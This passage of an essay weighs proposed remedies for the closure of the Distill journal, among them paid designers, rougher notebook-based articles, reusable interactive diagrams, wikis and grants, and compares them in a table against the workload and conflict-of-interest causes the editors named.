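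A commenter replied that Distill's problems were operational, not structural, and that money could fix them entirely. The commenter thought it was far from normal in publishing for a senior editor to spend 50 hours on one draft, and that less senior machine learning practitioners, visualisation designers and web engineers could do the work instead. Their salaries would be high for a non-profit, but there were plenty of them to hire. The commenter accepted that money couldn't easily replace the prestige and vision of people associated with Distill, such as Mike Bostock, who created D3.js, a widely used library for interactive charts on web pages.

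On hours alone, this is convincing. A full-time editor works roughly 2,000 hours a year. Even the higher estimate for mentoring Distill's first 12 papers, 960 hours over about two years, would have taken only this share of one editor's time:

$$\frac{960}{2 \times 2000} = 0.24$$

One paid editor could have done all of it in about a quarter of the working week, leaving the rest for reviews, rejected submissions and the template.

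A more sceptical commenter replied that a journal like this needs at least two full-time editors committed to its mission. The commenter thought Distill had lacked highly skilled people with a particular aesthetic sense, and that hiring a few engineers and designers wouldn't achieve the same result. Somebody would also have to train the new staff and preserve the journal's vision, the commenter added. For the first six months or so, managing them would take more work than doing everything alone, so a part-time editor who delegated to junior staff would soon burn out.

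The sceptic guessed that a new attempt would be ten times more likely to succeed if its editor had a skilled co-founder with the same vision, worked on it full time for at least a while, and had a plan for teaching either the skills to junior recruits or the taste to experts. The sceptic later decided that this reply had been too negative and that it would be exciting to see someone try again with proper funding. In the end, both commenters wanted another attempt and thought that money couldn't buy the vision.

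The ten-times figure is only a guess, but the point about supervision fits what Distill's editors reported. A designer can improve an author's diagrams, but only someone who understands the mathematics can see when the whole approach is wrong. Goh's momentum article shows that several people can together supply the rare mix of skills, but Carter and Olah, who helped Goh, both knew machine learning as well as design.

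Whether money would also have eased the conflict between mentoring and judging depends on who gets it. If a journal pays designers to help authors but gives them no say over acceptance, the editor who decides needn't have spent weeks championing the draft. If it pays its existing editors for their formerly volunteer work, they still have to reject people they've mentored.

Neither arrangement would have made the editors' own articles look less like self-promotion. Corporate money might have made things worse, because The Scholarly Kitchen had already criticised Distill's ties to Google, but a foundation grant would have avoided that. The editors didn't discuss paid staff in the Distill post, so it isn't clear whether they considered them. The Alignment Journal, whose founders also think unpaid committees are a flawed model, is spending its money on reviewers instead.

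### Accepting rougher articles

In a separate online discussion about building better preprint sites, another commenter argued that Distill's standards for communication had been far too high. The commenter understood Distill's strategy of seeking prestige for work that traditionally "doesn't count", but thought it had failed and that Distill might have done better with lower standards or more conventional research.

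The alternative was to start from a Jupyter notebook of runnable code, which software would convert into a web page for the author to tidy up a little. The commenter thought the result would often still be better than a PDF, even if the writing was mediocre and the diagrams ugly. Someone else in the discussion asked an astrophysicist about including code in preprints and got a delighted answer, though that is only one person's opinion.

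Distill listed "novel research results" among the kinds of article it published, alongside exposition and commentary. One of the commenter's mistaken premises was that Distill wanted explanations of important concepts rather than new results. Oderinwale similarly wrote that its goal was to clarify existing findings, not to introduce new ones.

The commenter also found it striking that Distill had burned people out despite "world-class support and funding". The support was real, but the editors were volunteers. The best-documented funding was for the prize, which Distill still advertises on its home page and which goes to authors rather than editors.

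Lower standards would still have cut the workload more directly than any other proposal. Authors would have needed less design skill, and editors would have had less to fix. Editors would also have found it easier to reject authors they had mentored less, although readers could still have objected to the editors' own articles. Distill never really tested this, because its editors kept the same acceptance standards in 2018 and later preferred to stop rather than lower the journal's quality.

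Readers would probably have lost something under the proposal. Few had opened the notebooks that came with some Distill articles, which suggests that most want a diagram that works on the page and have little interest in the code. A journal of rough articles would also have offered authors less, since they could put a converted notebook online themselves. In practice the proposal is close to self-publication, which may be why it came up in a discussion of preprint sites.

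Simple visual additions have since become common in ordinary papers. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Review and Analysis of Scientific Paper Embellishments*, examined 1,470 visualisation papers from three conferences between 2019 and 2024. About a quarter of the papers (374) had small visual elements in the running text, such as an icon beside a term, a word coloured to match a line in a figure, or a chart the height of a letter. At the IEEE VIS conference in 2024, the share was about 49 per cent.

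This suggests that researchers will add visual aids for readers when doing so takes little enough effort, even without a dedicated journal to encourage them. But people who study visualisation already have the design skills that most machine learning researchers lack. Hong and colleagues also noted that hardly anyone has tested whether these aids make papers easier to read, so the popularity of the aids doesn't show that a rough visual is better than none.

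### Making good articles cheaper to build

Oderinwale hoped to keep Distill's quality while reducing the labour. The main proposal was modularity, in which authors would share and reuse the parts of an explanation instead of building each one from scratch.

Oderinwale's example was t-SNE, a method that flattens data with many dimensions into a two-dimensional map. The map can change a lot with a setting called perplexity, and a researcher who reads an ordinary applied paper may learn which value the authors chose but not why, or what a different value would have done. Distill had published an interactive article in 2016 that let readers change the perplexity and see the result. Under Oderinwale's proposal, anyone who used t-SNE in a later paper could cite the article's interactive diagram and embed it in the web version of their paper, where readers could operate it.

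Some of what this requires already exists. arXiv has begun to offer papers as web pages, and Distill released its diagrams and text under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution. Oderinwale acknowledged that the harder problem is making a large stock of explanations in the first place. Reuse also works best for standard methods that appear in hundreds of papers, whereas Distill articles often explained something that nobody had drawn before.

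Hong and colleagues also attributed Distill's end to the "substantial human effort" that its content required. They said so in a single sentence and cited only the journal's home page, which doesn't explain why Distill stopped, so their claim adds little independent evidence. Their account of their own work is more useful. They decorated their paper with the same kinds of visual elements they were studying, and found it time-consuming to decide what to add, design the graphics and find the right code. Language models helped with the code, but only when the instructions were very specific.

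Coding models have improved a great deal since 2021, so building an interactive diagram should now take an author much less time. That would ease the shortage of web development skills and, in part, the shortage of time. Authors would still have to decide which diagram to build. When Greydanus described writing for Distill, much of the effort went into rereading a textbook, watching lectures and working at a whiteboard. Greydanus thought most of the frustration was "growing pains" and that the process made for a better researcher. Better tools save little of that time, and an author who skipped that work would probably write a worse explanation.

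Oderinwale's second proposal was to let a community share the work, as Wikipedia and open-source projects do. Readers could comment directly on a passage or help edit it, which would be easier than raising an issue on GitHub, as Distill's readers had to do. Oderinwale acknowledged that people might not take part. alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on arXiv papers, has no comments on most of them, and researchers may hesitate to criticise colleagues in public.

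Besides changing the workload, a full wiki would let contributors improve a shared page without anyone having to accept or reject a mentee's paper, and an editor who wrote half the page wouldn't be promoting a personal publication. But Oderinwale pointed out that wikis make it less clear who contributed what. Academics would then get even less credit than they did from Distill.

The third proposal was institutional support, through grants and better ways of recognising explanatory work. Universities could compare an explanation's citations only with those of other explanations, and count how often people reuse its diagrams or code. A shared publisher could pay for the permanent identifiers that make small web projects easier to cite. Without such changes, Oderinwale expected projects like Distill to attract mainly people outside academia, as Distill had in its early years.

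Grants seem the most promising of these measures, because they can pay for the extra months a good tutorial takes. But they don't give the author design skills or relieve an editor who has to mentor the author and then decide on the article.

### How the remedies compare

The table sets these proposals, and the editors' own preference for self-publication, against the causes that the editors named.

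| Remedy | Unpaid hours | Rare skills | Very high standards | Judging the people one mentors | Editors' own articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire designers and engineers | Eases | Eases in part | Makes them easier to meet | Eases only if the mentors have no vote | Leaves |
| Two full-time editors | Eases | Eases if the right people exist | Makes them easier to meet | Leaves | Leaves |
| Accept rougher articles | Eases | Eases | Removes | Eases in part | Leaves |
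| Reusable parts and coding tools | Eases in part | Eases in part | Makes them easier to meet | Leaves | Leaves |
| A wiki | Spreads them over more people | Eases in part | Probably lowers them | Removes | Mostly removes |
| Grants and academic credit | Eases for authors | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Self-publication | Eases for editors only | Leaves | Lets each author decide | Removes | Removes |

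Most of the outside proposals would reduce the work but keep a journal whose editors sometimes judge their mentees and publish their own papers in it. Self-publication removes both conflicts of interest but leaves authors with as much work as before. A funder could combine the two approaches by paying experienced people to mentor authors from the start of a project, giving the mentors no power over publication and letting them become co-authors when they've earned it. The funder would still have to find the mentors, and the sceptical commenter's doubts about hiring people for their taste would apply to them too.
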